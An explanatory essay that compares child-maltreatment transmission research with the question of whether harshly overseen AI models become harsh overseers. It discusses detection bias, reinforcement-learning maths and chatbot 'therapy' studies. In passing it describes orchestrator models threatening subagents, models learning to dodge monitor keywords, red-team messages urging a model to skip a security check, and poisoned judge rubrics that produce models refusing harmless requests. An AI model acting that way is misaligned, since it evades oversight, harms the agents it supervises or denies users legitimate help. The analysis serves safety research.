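Researchers returned to the cohort from Widom's 1989 study: 908 people with documented abuse or neglect in childhood and 667 others from the same neighbourhoods, matched for age, sex, race and approximate social class. In 2009 and 2010 the team interviewed 649 of them, then aged 47 on average, and 697 of their children, aged almost 23 on average. It then searched child protection agency files for reports that cohort members had maltreated a child.

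This gave the team three sources: official files, the parents' own reports and their children's reports. Overall, 21.4% of the people with a documented history of maltreatment had an official report against them, compared with 11.7% of the comparison group. After the team adjusted for age, sex, race and childhood neighbourhood, the odds were twice as high (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.85). Results from the parents' and children's reports were less consistent. Each cell below gives the maltreated group's rate first, then the comparison group's.

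| Type of maltreatment | Official files | Parents' own reports | Children's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 6.9% and 5.4% | 26.4% and 23.9% | 26.9% and 20.7% |
| Sexual abuse | 7.7% and 3.4%* | 3.3% and 1.9% | 13.0% and 4.0%* |
| Neglect | 18.0% and 9.5%* | 41.7% and 29.0%* | 69.0% and 59.0%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Where the team used several questionnaires for one type of maltreatment, the table shows the result with the largest gap, which makes transmission look stronger than the full results do. On the team's other measure of parents' neglect, for example, the two groups were almost equal, at 53.2% and 51.4%.

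No source showed a significant increase in physical abuse, although most theories of the cycle predict one. However, Widom's data can't rule out an effect of the size that other studies found. Only 108 of the people in the official-records analysis had suffered physical abuse. Their adjusted odds of a report for physical abuse were 1.11 times those of the comparison group, with an interval from 0.40 to 3.04. Madigan and colleagues' meta-analysis found a pooled effect for physical abuse of *d* = 0.41, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.1, well inside that interval.

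The team then looked for detection bias directly. If the authorities were equally likely to notice maltreatment in both groups, parents who admitted it should have been equally likely to have an official file. But 30.9% of those with a history of maltreatment had one, compared with 15.0% of the others. Among children who said they had suffered maltreatment, the figures were 29.3% and 15.4%. This difference could account for the entire gap in official reports, because the detection rates among parents differ by a factor of 2.1 and the overall report rates (21.4% and 11.7%) by only 1.8.

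That calculation assumes that an admission means the same thing in both groups. Parents who were maltreated as children might do more serious or more frequent harm than other parents who give the same answers on a questionnaire, and their cases would then reach the authorities more often. One of Widom's results fits this explanation. When the cohort was about 29 years old, 4.7% of the maltreated group said a court had taken custody of a child of theirs in the past year, compared with 1.6% of the comparison group. Courts usually need stronger grounds to remove a child than a neighbour needs to make a report. But a judge who knows a parent's history may be more willing to act on it, as in the custody case that troubled Zigler.

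Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017) make the strongest criticism of the detection explanation in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment*. Child protection agencies don't make reports to themselves, so if contact with social services exposes families to extra surveillance, they argue, the extra reports should come from the professionals watching those families. If surveillance raised the number of repeat reports by half, from 100 to 150, at least 50 of the 150, or a third, would have to come from mental health and social service staff. In records covering 825,763 American children, fewer than 10% of repeat reports over three years came only from such staff. Drake and colleagues estimated that surveillance had increased repeat reports among families receiving services by about 4.5% at three months and 1.8% at three years.

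Another finding counts against heavy surveillance bias. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* (2023) examined children who had a first report of neglect and at least one later referral. Among those whose records named the source each time, 94% had a later referral from a different kind of source, such as a teacher after a doctor. Staff in one system can't see the confidential reports made in another, so they were probably not all reacting to an earlier report.

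These studies make it unlikely that watchful social workers doubled the number of reports in Widom's cohort, but they don't exclude other kinds of detection bias. Most of the evidence from Drake and colleagues concerns repeat reports about the same child within three years, whereas Widom's cases involve parents whose own childhood files were decades old. Drake and colleagues also followed women into motherhood in a smaller regional dataset and found similar or weaker effects. But counting who makes reports can't show how caseworkers handle them, such as whether they take a call more seriously after finding the parent's old file.

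Professionals don't look equally hard for abuse in every family. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of children admitted to 39 hospitals with traumatic brain injuries. Doctors ordered a skeletal survey, a set of X-rays that can reveal hidden fractures, for 84% of Black infants and 67.8% of White infants. If hidden fractures were equally common in both groups and were found only through these surveys, doctors would find them about 24% more often in Black infants. In another study, minority patients with head injuries were twice as likely to be evaluated for abuse and have it reported, and the disparity was greatest where the estimated risk of abuse was low.

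Asking people directly about maltreatment avoids the problem of unequal official attention but introduces other errors. *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity* (Francis, Tsaligopoulou and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies that had both self-reports and more objective measures of maltreatment, mainly official records. The two correlated at only 0.32, so each method identifies partly different people. It remains uncertain how much of the gap Widom found in official records came from closer watching and how much from real differences in parenting.

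### The same arithmetic with models

Detection bias needs no prejudice on anyone's part, only an unequal chance of being caught. Let *p* be the true rate of misconduct and *s* the probability that an audit catches a given case. If the audit makes no false accusations, then

observed rate = *p* × *s*.

If two groups of overseers, one trained harshly and one mildly, each made unjustified threats in 200 of 1,000 sessions, the true rate would be 20% in both. A developer who worried more about the harshly trained models might audit them more closely, catching 31% of their bad sessions and 15% of the other group's, which are roughly the detection rates among Widom's parents. The audits would find 62 bad sessions in the harshly trained group and 30 in the other, giving published rates of 6.2% and 3.0%. Harsh training would appear to double the rate of threats even though it had no effect.

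More data wouldn't correct this bias. With a million sessions per group, the audited rates would still be 6.2% and 3.0%, and the smaller margins of error would make the false conclusion look more certain. A researcher could recover the true rate by dividing each audited rate by its catch rate (0.31 and 0.15), but would first have to measure the catch rates, for example by planting cases of misconduct.

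False alarms can widen the gap. If the closer audit also mislabelled 5% of the 800 sound sessions, it would add 40 cases to the first group's 62, bringing the count to 102, more than three times the other group's 30. A suspicious auditor could easily make both errors, since someone who expects threats may mistake a blunt deadline for one.

Detection bias could also conceal a real effect. Suppose harsh training raised the true rate of threats from 20% to 30% of sessions, but the heavy monitoring that came with it also taught models to avoid the words that monitors look for. If audits caught only 10% of the harshly trained models' threatening sessions and 15% of the other group's, the observed rate would be 3% in both groups. Auditors would conclude that harsh training had no effect, even though it had made threats 50% more common.

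Developers very likely audit some models more than others. A developer that screened 30% of a model's reinforcement-learning transcripts, instead of the 15% that Anthropic screened for Opus 5, would find about twice as many problems with the same tools, and one that screened none would find nothing. A count of published incidents would then make the most careful developer look the worst. Comparisons between developers are particularly weak because each chooses how much to check and publish.

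Bias can also arise when the same judge rates both the training and the outcome. *Intergenerational transmission of child maltreatment using a multi-informant multi-generation family design* (Buisman, Pittner and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of measuring transmission among 395 members of 63 Dutch families. Abuse appeared to pass between generations whichever method was used. Neglect appeared to do so only when the same person reported on both the neglect they had suffered and the neglect they had committed. Someone who applies the word "neglect" broadly will use it for both their childhood and their own parenting, which makes the two look linked even if they are unrelated.

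An AI study would repeat this error if the same grader scored how harsh a model's training was and how harshly the model later supervised. A developer whose staff write tersely may train its models on terse feedback and also produce models that write tersely. If the grader treats terse language as hostile, it would rate both the training and the supervision as harsh, even if neither involved threats or punishment.

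### Causes in common

Even a perfectly fair audit would not remove confounding. Parents can pass on both genes and poverty to their children, so either could link maltreatment across two generations even if being maltreated had no effect on whether people maltreat their own children.

Researchers in the Avon study identified 162 maltreated children among 14,138. Of these, 10% had mothers whose own parents had been physically cruel, compared with 3% of children whom the authorities had never investigated. For fathers, the figures were 11% and 5%. Neither link remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for background factors such as the mother's age, education and psychiatric history. The only link that remained significant was with sexual abuse in the mother's childhood.

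The other links may still be real, because some of the factors that researchers adjust for may be steps by which the abuse had its effect. In the English study by Dixon and colleagues, becoming a parent before 21, a history of mental illness and living with a violent adult together accounted for 53% of the link between generations. Adjusting for those circumstances would remove part of the real effect if childhood abuse had led to them, but would be right if they had arisen for other reasons. The statistics are the same in both cases, so researchers have to know what came first.

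Ordinary adjustment also works only for causes that someone has measured. *Causal and common risk pathways linking childhood maltreatment*, a study of maltreatment and later violence from a partner, gives this as a reason to study twins. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home, so what they share can't explain why the twin who suffered more maltreatment later fared worse. Something that affected only one twin, such as an illness, could still explain it.

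Twin studies are one kind of quasi-experiment, which imitates an experiment by comparing people whose circumstances differ for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Adoption studies are another. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* explains that biological parents who have no contact with a child can influence it only through their genes, while adoptive parents can influence it only through upbringing. Researchers have also studied children who grew up in Romanian orphanages under the Ceaușescu regime, when poverty and bans on contraception led families to abandon thousands of babies. National policy determined which children suffered neglect more than the traits of any particular family did.

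Baldwin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems*, combined 34 quasi-experimental studies with 54,646 participants. The link between maltreatment and later mental health problems had an effect size (*d*) of 0.56 before adjustment for confounding and 0.31 afterwards (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). The estimate fell by 45% but stayed clearly above zero, and the results were similar across study designs. In the studies that reported both unadjusted and adjusted estimates, the adjusted estimate was slightly lower, at 0.26.

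These studies looked at mental health, so they don't measure how much being maltreated causes parents to maltreat, but they show how much of a well-established association can come from other causes. Nobody knows whether the association for transmission in families would shrink by the same proportion. If it did, Madigan and colleagues' pooled estimate would fall from 0.45 to about 0.25. The chance that a randomly chosen parent with a history of maltreatment scores higher for maltreating their own children than one without would then drop from 62% to 57%.

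Comparisons between commercial models are confounded too, because the developer that decides how to oversee a model's training also chooses its data, its size and the instructions it follows as an orchestrator.

Suppose company A oversaw its model's training more harshly than company B did, and A's orchestrator makes eight threats per hundred rejections while B's makes two. A researcher gives A's model B's instructions, and its rate falls to three. The instructions then explain five of the six extra threats. The remaining one could come from the harsh oversight, or equally from the base model, whose training data may have included more text about bullying managers. No number of additional transcripts from these models would separate the two explanations, because the comparison includes only two companies.

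A model's traits can also affect how it is overseen. AIFS notes that, on the genetic account of aggression, a parent's punishment may be a response to the child's temperament. Developers likewise have reason to inspect and penalise a model more if it cheats on its early tasks. Perhaps a model that is good at finding loopholes is also quick to suspect other models of using them. It would receive harsh oversight and later become a suspicious overseer, but its suspicion would come from traits it had before the harsh oversight.

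Successive models from the same developer are the nearest equivalent of siblings. They often share data, staff and methods, so comparing them removes some of the differences between companies. But developers usually change many things at once between versions, so it is hard to say what caused the shifts in severity that Sunkavalli found when one version replaced another. A useful natural experiment would require a developer to change its oversight for reasons unrelated to the models, such as the closure of a firm that supplied human testers.

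### How few studies met basic standards

Thornberry and colleagues checked how well research on families had dealt with such problems. They screened about 1,000 titles and abstracts and found 47 studies that measured maltreatment in two generations. They judged each against 11 standards. A good study, in their view, should

- draw a representative sample and keep most of its participants;
- include people without a history of maltreatment, and check that they really have none;
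- account for earlier differences between the groups;
- collect information as events happen, from different sources for each generation;
- observe both groups for the same length of time, and for long enough;
- define maltreatment clearly and measure it with tested methods.

Most of the 47 studies met fewer than half of the standards. The positive results were also concentrated among the weaker studies. Of 24 weaker studies that compared parents' memories with official files on their children, 20 found at least some support for transmission. So did seven of the eight in which one person reported on both generations. Among the nine strongest studies, four found general support, three found support for only one type of maltreatment, and two found none.

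Counting results in this way is crude, because a small study can miss a real effect. Poor methods probably didn't create the whole association, since study rigour made a significant difference only for physical abuse in Madigan and colleagues' later meta-analysis. But even a study that met all 11 standards could fail to account for shared genes, so the remaining association doesn't measure a causal effect.

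Thornberry and colleagues also offer a reason the idea seemed so well established. Their search for original studies found 31 reviews that discussed the subject, almost two for every three studies. Many didn't assess the quality of the research they cited, so they kept repeating a small and fragile body of evidence. The same could happen with AI if dozens of articles repeated one striking transcript of a threatening orchestrator and each seemed to add support.

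Widom's 1989 study came closest to the ideal, meeting ten of the 11 standards. As a test of transmission, it failed the remaining one, the choice of measure, because it counted arrests for child abuse, which are rare since social services handle most cases. About ten people in the maltreated group (1.1%) and about seven in the comparison group (1.0%) had been arrested. With so few arrests, the study could have missed even a large difference in how the two groups treated their children. A study of AI overseers would have the same weakness if it counted only the most extreme sanctions, such as ending a subagent's run without cause, and these were rare in both groups.

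## What could harsh oversight in training mean for a model?

Maltreatment in families involves an adult harming or neglecting a child and the child living through it, though researchers disagree about the threshold. Nothing in a model's training corresponds to this so plainly. With the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models, giving one copy of a model positive scores and another negative ones would produce two identical models. The scores therefore can't be used to treat one copy kindly and the other cruelly, although people often describe them as reward and punishment. Other features of training do change the model, and a study of transmission would have to use one of those as its exposure.

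### Why the sign of a score usually doesn't matter

Write π(*y*) for the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a question, and *R*(*y*) for the score of that answer. Let ∇ log π(*y*) stand for the direction in which to change the parameters to make *y* more likely. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, move the parameters in the direction

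average of *R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*),

where the average runs over answers that the model itself produces. High-scoring answers pull the parameters toward themselves, and answers with negative scores push them away.

Now suppose a stern developer subtracts a constant *c* from every score. The direction becomes

average of *R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*) − *c* × average of ∇ log π(*y*).

The second average is zero. Each answer turns up with probability π(*y*), so the average is the sum of π(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*) over all possible answers. Since ∇ log π(*y*) equals ∇π(*y*) / π(*y*), this is the sum of ∇π(*y*), or the change in the total probability of all answers. That total is always 1, so its change is zero. *KL for a KL* (2026) gives the same proof line by line. Intuitively, lowering every score would mean making every answer less likely at once, which is impossible.

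The proof concerns the average update, and a real update uses only a small sample of answers. Many developers therefore have the model answer each question several times and compare the answers with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method of this kind, the number that multiplies ∇ log π(*y*) is not the raw score but the advantage, which *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) defines as

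advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a model answers a question four times and two graders score each answer. One grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other gives 0 and −1.

| Answer | Score from the rewarding grader | Score from the punishing grader | Advantage with either grader |
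|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D (correct) | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The means are 0.5 and −0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both cases, so the advantages are identical. With the same random seed, training with either grader would produce a model with identical parameters.

Making the punishment heavier has no effect here either. If the punishing grader gave −100 instead of −1, the standard deviation would also grow a hundredfold, so the advantages would stay the same. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that none can exceed √(*G* − 1) in size, where *G* is the number of answers. With four answers, the limit is about 1.73, no matter how low the score is.

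The same reasoning applies to severe graders like those in Sunkavalli's study. If a severe grader marked every essay down by the same amount, replacing it with a lenient one would make no difference to a model trained on the scores with GRPO. An experiment on severe grades that only lowered every score equally would find no transmission, because the severity would not affect the model's training.

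However, a constant shift in the scores can alter the update when developers cap the weights they give to answers. They use these weights because one program often generates the answers while another updates the parameters, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. They usually cap the weights to keep training stable. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that with capped weights the second average is no longer zero, so the shift does not cancel out. Subtracting the group mean still removes the shift before the update, though capping can bias the update in other ways.

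### Harsh scoring that does change the model

A strict grader affects training when it changes how the answers' scores compare. If it raises the pass mark so that answer D fails too, the scores become 1, 0, 0, 0, and training makes D less likely instead of more likely. If it fails all four answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so extreme strictness can reduce training rather than make it harsher.

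Penalties can also change which behaviour scores highest. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*w*. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if its expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*, is above zero, which requires *p* to exceed *w* / (1 + *w*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% likely. This kind of harshness should produce a more cautious model. Subtracting the same constant from all three scores would not change these thresholds, because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

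Developers use targeted penalties for ordinary reasons. The training method in *C-GRPO* (2026) scores most answers as right or wrong, but gives −1 to any answer with fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight different characters, to keep the model from collapsing into junk output. Nobody would call this penalty abuse, but it changes the model in a way that subtracting 1 from every score wouldn't.

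One enormous penalty can keep a model from learning much else. If four answers score 1, 0, 1 and −1,000, their advantages are about 0.578, 0.576, 0.578 and −1.732. The model learns to avoid the fourth answer but almost nothing about which of the other three was wrong. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization* treats this as a fault that corrupted scores can cause. A developer who chose to punish one offence extremely heavily would cause the same fault and produce a less well-trained model.

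Whether scores are positive or negative matters when an agent receives one at every step and can decide when to stop. Subtracting 1 from each step's score lowers the total for a three-step route by 3 points and for a ten-step route by 10, so it affects longer routes more. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from imitation learning, in which a second network scores how closely each step resembles an expert's. The expert moves from a start to a midpoint and then to the goal. Under one common scoring formula, which never goes below zero, these two steps earn about 0.3 and 0.48. Going back to the start and repeating the first step earns another 0.3. With later scores discounted by 1% per step, the agent earns about 1.06 by taking this detour before reaching the goal, compared with about 0.77 for the direct route.

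Negative scores have the opposite effect. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that excessive penalties may lead an agent to end an episode without finishing its task. Han and Hu describe the usual set-up for language models, in which the score arrives once, at the end of the answer, so shifting the scores causes neither bias. But an agent that lost a point for every message or tool call could learn to stop early, perhaps before it had checked its work.

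Even where negative scores matter, they needn't make an agent fearful. Value-based methods learn to estimate how good each action is, then choose the best. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that shifting all rewards down made such agents explore more, while shifting them up made them more conservative. Lowering the rewards works like raising the agent's starting estimates. The actions it tries turn out worse than estimated, so the untried ones look better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained an agent to tune another algorithm, every negative shift outperformed every positive one. These results provide little direct evidence about language models, which mostly learn by policy gradients, but they are a reason not to guess a score's effect from how a person would feel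 about it.

Training a model only on its failures can improve its performance, even though it sounds like the harshest regime. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that trained two small Qwen models on mathematics in different ways. One method made wrong answers less likely and never reinforced right ones. It improved the models' chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts for every *k* up to 256, and often matched or beat standard methods. Reinforcing only right answers improved the first attempt but made the answers less varied, so the models did worse when they had many attempts.

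This is consistent with the derivation, in which making wrong answers less likely and making right answers more likely are the same goal, because the derivation describes an ideal average, while practical training takes finite steps based on a few sampled answers. Pushing up one correct answer concentrates probability on it, whereas pushing down a wrong one spreads probability over the alternatives that were already fairly probable. The difference is real, but it concerns variety in mathematical answers. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) also found that wrong answers can be very informative, especially near misses. A high proportion of failures in training may therefore reflect well-chosen examples rather than cruelty.

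Adversarial training seems more likely to have a lasting effect that matters for oversight. Human testers or models search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer then trains it to respond properly to them. This is one use of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Adversarial training changes which situations the model learns from, regardless of the scores its answers receive.

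A model might receive messages that claim to come from an administrator and ask it to skip a security check. Suppose 2 in 100 of these messages are fraudulent in ordinary use, but 60 in 100 are fraudulent in training because testers wrote so many of them. If the model can't tell fraudulent messages from real ones and both errors are penalized equally, it scores best in training by refusing every request. In ordinary use, the same policy would be wrong 98% of the time. The model would behave as though it distrusted people, but only because it had learned from unrepresentative messages. A developer can counter this by adding harmless requests that look suspicious to the training data, so two models with equally aggressive testers could end up with very different levels of suspicion.

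### What a model can read

Adversarial prompts also differ from scores in that the model receives them as input. A language model's only input is its context, which is usually text. A grader computes the score after the answer is complete, and the training program uses it to decide how far to move the parameters. The score normally never enters the context, so it can affect the model only through the parameters. In the example of the two graders, the parameters would be identical, so the model could not detect which grader it had.

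Developers can put the verdict into text. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews methods that place failed attempts in the prompt as examples to avoid, or label them as mistakes in the training data. An agent that retries after seeing a test fail has also read a kind of verdict. The wording could matter in these cases, because "this answer is wrong" and "this answer is pathetic" are different inputs even if both lead to the same score.

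When the harshness is in text the model can read, training may teach the model only to respond to that hostile text, or it may teach the model to produce it.

| Readable exposure | How the model meets it | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Threats in prompts, such as "fail and we will delete you" | As input before its answer | High-scoring answers to threats |
| Hostile test conversations | As the tester's side of a dialogue | High-scoring replies to hostility |
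| Critiques by a harsh grader | As input when it revises its work, or as examples to imitate | Better revisions in the first case, harsh critiques in the second |
| Documents about how people treat AI systems | As text to predict in pretraining | The descriptions themselves |

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the probability of the model's own words given the prompt, not the probability of the prompt. A developer who added a threat to 100,000 prompts would be training the model to work under threat, which might mean trying harder or hiding its failures, but wouldn't directly be training it to threaten anyone. A second model trained to imitate a grader's harsh critiques would get direct practice in writing them. Both models received "harsh oversight", but there is much more reason to expect the second to write harshly when it oversees other models.

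A small amount of fine-tuning text can strongly affect what a model writes about itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced models' statements about themselves through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Denials that an AI has feelings or consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. Those dialogues contained about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, yet after fine-tuning the models used first-person AI language by default.

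News reports, research papers and online discussions describe human feedback, red teaming and the replacement of old models, often in dramatic terms. A model trained on these documents can draw on them to give a detailed account of harsh training, whether or not its own training was harsh. This makes it harder to learn about a model's training by asking the model.

### Models on the couch

Several models have given such accounts. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2026; preprint December 2025), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues treated commercial chatbots as psychotherapy clients. The researcher played the therapist, promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard", and used questions intended for human clients to ask about early experiences, relationships, failure and the future. The models then filled in standard questionnaires on anxiety, shame and other traits.

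ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini took part. Gemini compared human feedback to "strict parents", said it had "learned to fear the loss function" (the measure of error that training reduces) and called red teaming "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Grok said fine-tuning had left it with a lingering caution, and ChatGPT described the strain of being judged both on helping people and on refusing them. No prompt described training as punishment or testing as abuse. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings to report.

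To find out what produced these stories, the researchers ran 525 more sessions with five versions of the three participating chatbots. They coded each answer for themes such as punishment or shame, constant evaluation, and being replaceable. Starting a new conversation for every question barely changed the total number of themes, so the models weren't simply elaborating on their earlier answers. Telling a model mid-session that it didn't see its training as punishment didn't detectably reduce the themes either, though the correction itself used the word "punishment" and may have kept the model on the subject.

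The emotional language depended heavily on how the interviewer behaved. One experiment compared four interview styles and ended each session with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale scored from 0 to 21. Scores of 10 or more count as moderate or severe anxiety in people.

| Interview style | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
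|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 | None | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Model told to reject misleading talk of feelings | 0.00 | None | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognition doesn't explain the difference. In another experiment, in which the models had to call themselves "the model", talk of punishment and shame disappeared from all 175 answers, although 60% still mentioned training explicitly. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the same instructions told the models to use unemotional language and avoid trauma terms.

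Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint. The descriptions sound like confessions when the questioner is warm and become technical when the questioner is neutral. They point out that the themes appeared in the first answer of a fresh conversation and in a mock performance review with no therapist. They don't claim that the models are conscious or suffer, or that the stories are memories.

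A sceptic can accept nearly all of the data and explain it more simply. The models have learned in general terms how chatbots are made and how therapy clients talk, and they combine the two when asked, as chatbots, to talk like clients. The controls don't rule this out, because the follow-up experiments kept many of the same questions across their conditions. Even the neutral interviews asked about a recurring fear, a time the model "failed" and how it relates to the people who evaluate it. The question about evaluators drew the most themes of any, as one would expect, since evaluation is one of the themes.

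One of Gemini's claims strongly supports the sceptical reading. It said it had a "specific memory" of a hundred-billion-dollar error about the James Webb telescope, which had changed its personality. Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, made that error in early 2023, and it was widely reported in the press. The study used Gemini 3.0, a later model, so the "memory" is much more likely to come from published accounts than from anything that happened in its own training.

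Other research also gives reason not to take such stories at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly lowered them. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), twelve model configurations predicted how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or lie. When they saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but the same models did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). If Gemini calls itself cynical about users' motives, that tells us very little about whether it would be a suspicious overseer.

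Models may still have some knowledge of themselves. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) lists studies in which models accurately described behaviour they had learned in fine-tuning, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds that models have a measurable but limited ability to predict their own responses. The reasons for doubting models that claim to have feelings also apply to models that deny having them. Šekrst argues that a statement is evidence of an inner state only if it is about the speaker and that state helped to cause it. Trained confessions and trained denials both fail this test, so Claude's refusal is no better evidence than Gemini's complaint.

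Adults' accounts of childhood maltreatment are also unreliable, and they match official records only loosely. People forget, reinterpret the past in light of later troubles, and repeat what relatives have told them. But a person who recalls a beating was present for the childhood they describe, so the beating could at least have caused the memory. A model normally keeps no record of individual training steps that it could later consult. It has the parameters that training changed, and its training data included a great deal of text about models like itself.

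Researchers can check people's memories against records made at the time, and developers have much fuller records of their models' training, including the prompts, answers and scores. A useful study would train copies of one model under different regimes and test whether the copies trained more harshly described their training more harshly. Khadangi and colleagues could not run such a study with commercial products. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because a model that had read thousands of threats might talk about threats more without treating its subagents any differently.

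## How might training affect the way a model supervises?

Harsh oversight can have a lasting effect on how a model supervises only if it changes the parameters the model later uses to supervise. The model could learn to write like its overseer, adopt its overseer's idea of good work, pick up a trait that the overseer's scores carry by accident, or change its behaviour much more broadly. Experiments from 2026 give some support to each possibility, but they measured what the trained models wrote, preferred or did in their own tasks, and none tested how the models supervise other models.

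### Copying the overseer's text

A model trained to imitate an overseer's harsh critiques gets direct practice in writing them, whether or not anyone has treated it harshly. It is less clear what else the model learns from them. To study this, researchers fine-tuned open models on 1,000 chatbot answers to everyday questions, excluding any that named a model or company, and then asked the models who had made them. OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, identified itself as Claude in 2.8% of replies after training on human answers, and in 52.8% after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because OLMo's pretraining text contained many chatbot conversations, from which it had learned that the author of text in Claude's style calls itself Claude.

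Supervision style could work the same way, since pretraining text also describes many bullying bosses and patient teachers. If training on curt, fault-finding critiques led a model to write like a bullying boss, it might make threats that the critiques never contained.

One large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of replies after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But it didn't adopt all of Claude's behaviour. When the researchers asked about Taiwan, the model called the island an inalienable part of China in all five samples, while Claude hedged every time. A model could likewise learn to sound like a strict overseer without rejecting any more work.

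A follow-up experiment separated the model that wrote the answers from the model it was imitating. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered questions in the style of the other two, given either the other model's name or three unlabelled examples. The researchers trained three open student models on these answers, making 36 combinations. By a classifier's estimate, the students' writing moved 10.6 percentage points toward the imitated model. Their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their claims to be the model that wrote the answers stayed 17.7 points above those of a control trained on human answers. Part of that gap arose because training on human answers made students less likely to claim the identities they already had.

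The students therefore learned the imitated style and kept the writer's identity. If a developer has a severe, suspicious overseer rewrite its critiques politely and then trains a model on them, the model would probably learn the polite tone, but the rewriting might not remove everything else the overseer's text conveys.

These experiments used everyday answers rather than critiques, and what a model calls itself is a poor guide to how it behaves. A proper test of imitation would require training some copies of a model on harsh critiques and others on gentle critiques of the same work, then having them all review new work.

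### Adopting the overseer's standards

A grader can also influence a model without showing it any text. Training on the grader's choices makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer the grader prefers, so the model's answers pick up any bias in those choices.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, deliberately created such a bias by changing a judge's rubric, the written criteria it follows. An automated editor rewrote the rubric over several rounds. The search kept versions with which the judge still agreed with human ratings on a benchmark, the examples a developer would normally check. Among those, it favoured versions that led the judge to disagree with human ratings on other prompts. With the final helpfulness rubric, a Qwen judge's agreement with people rose from 72.8% to 73.2% on the benchmark but fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on the other prompts.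 In blind comparisons, people and other models generally preferred the new rubrics to the originals.

The researchers then had the judge label pairs of answers under the original rubric and under the biased one. They trained one copy of a Llama model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. A model that had done none of the labelling compared the two copies. If the rubric had made no difference, each copy would have won about half of the comparisons.

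| Task | Training labels | Test prompts | Win rate of the copy trained on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Other prompts only | Other prompts | 40.2% |
| Harmlessness | Other prompts only | Other prompts | 41.7% |
| Helpfulness | Both sets | Benchmark | 39.7% |
| Harmlessness | Both sets | Benchmark | 23.9% |

The judge did well on the benchmark, but the models trained on its labels did badly even on that same benchmark. Ding and colleagues explain that a benchmark measures agreement on a fixed set of comparisons, while training depends on all the judge's preferences over the training data.

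In the case studies, models absorbed the biases of the rubrics used to train them. One rubric favoured brevity, and the model trained under it gave one-token answers where a short explanation would have been better. Under another, refusing to engage counted as the safest choice, and the resulting model refused harmless requests. If that second model became a grader, it might pass the standard on by marking down other models for answering delicate questions.

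Judges can apply different standards even when they use the same rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small Qwen model on medical questions under five judges, all with the same rubric. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was therefore about half the gain from training under the best judge. Training under some judges also made the model's answers very long. Under OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 97% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4.2% before training. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, an explicit penalty for length brought answers back to nearly their original length without lowering the benchmark score.

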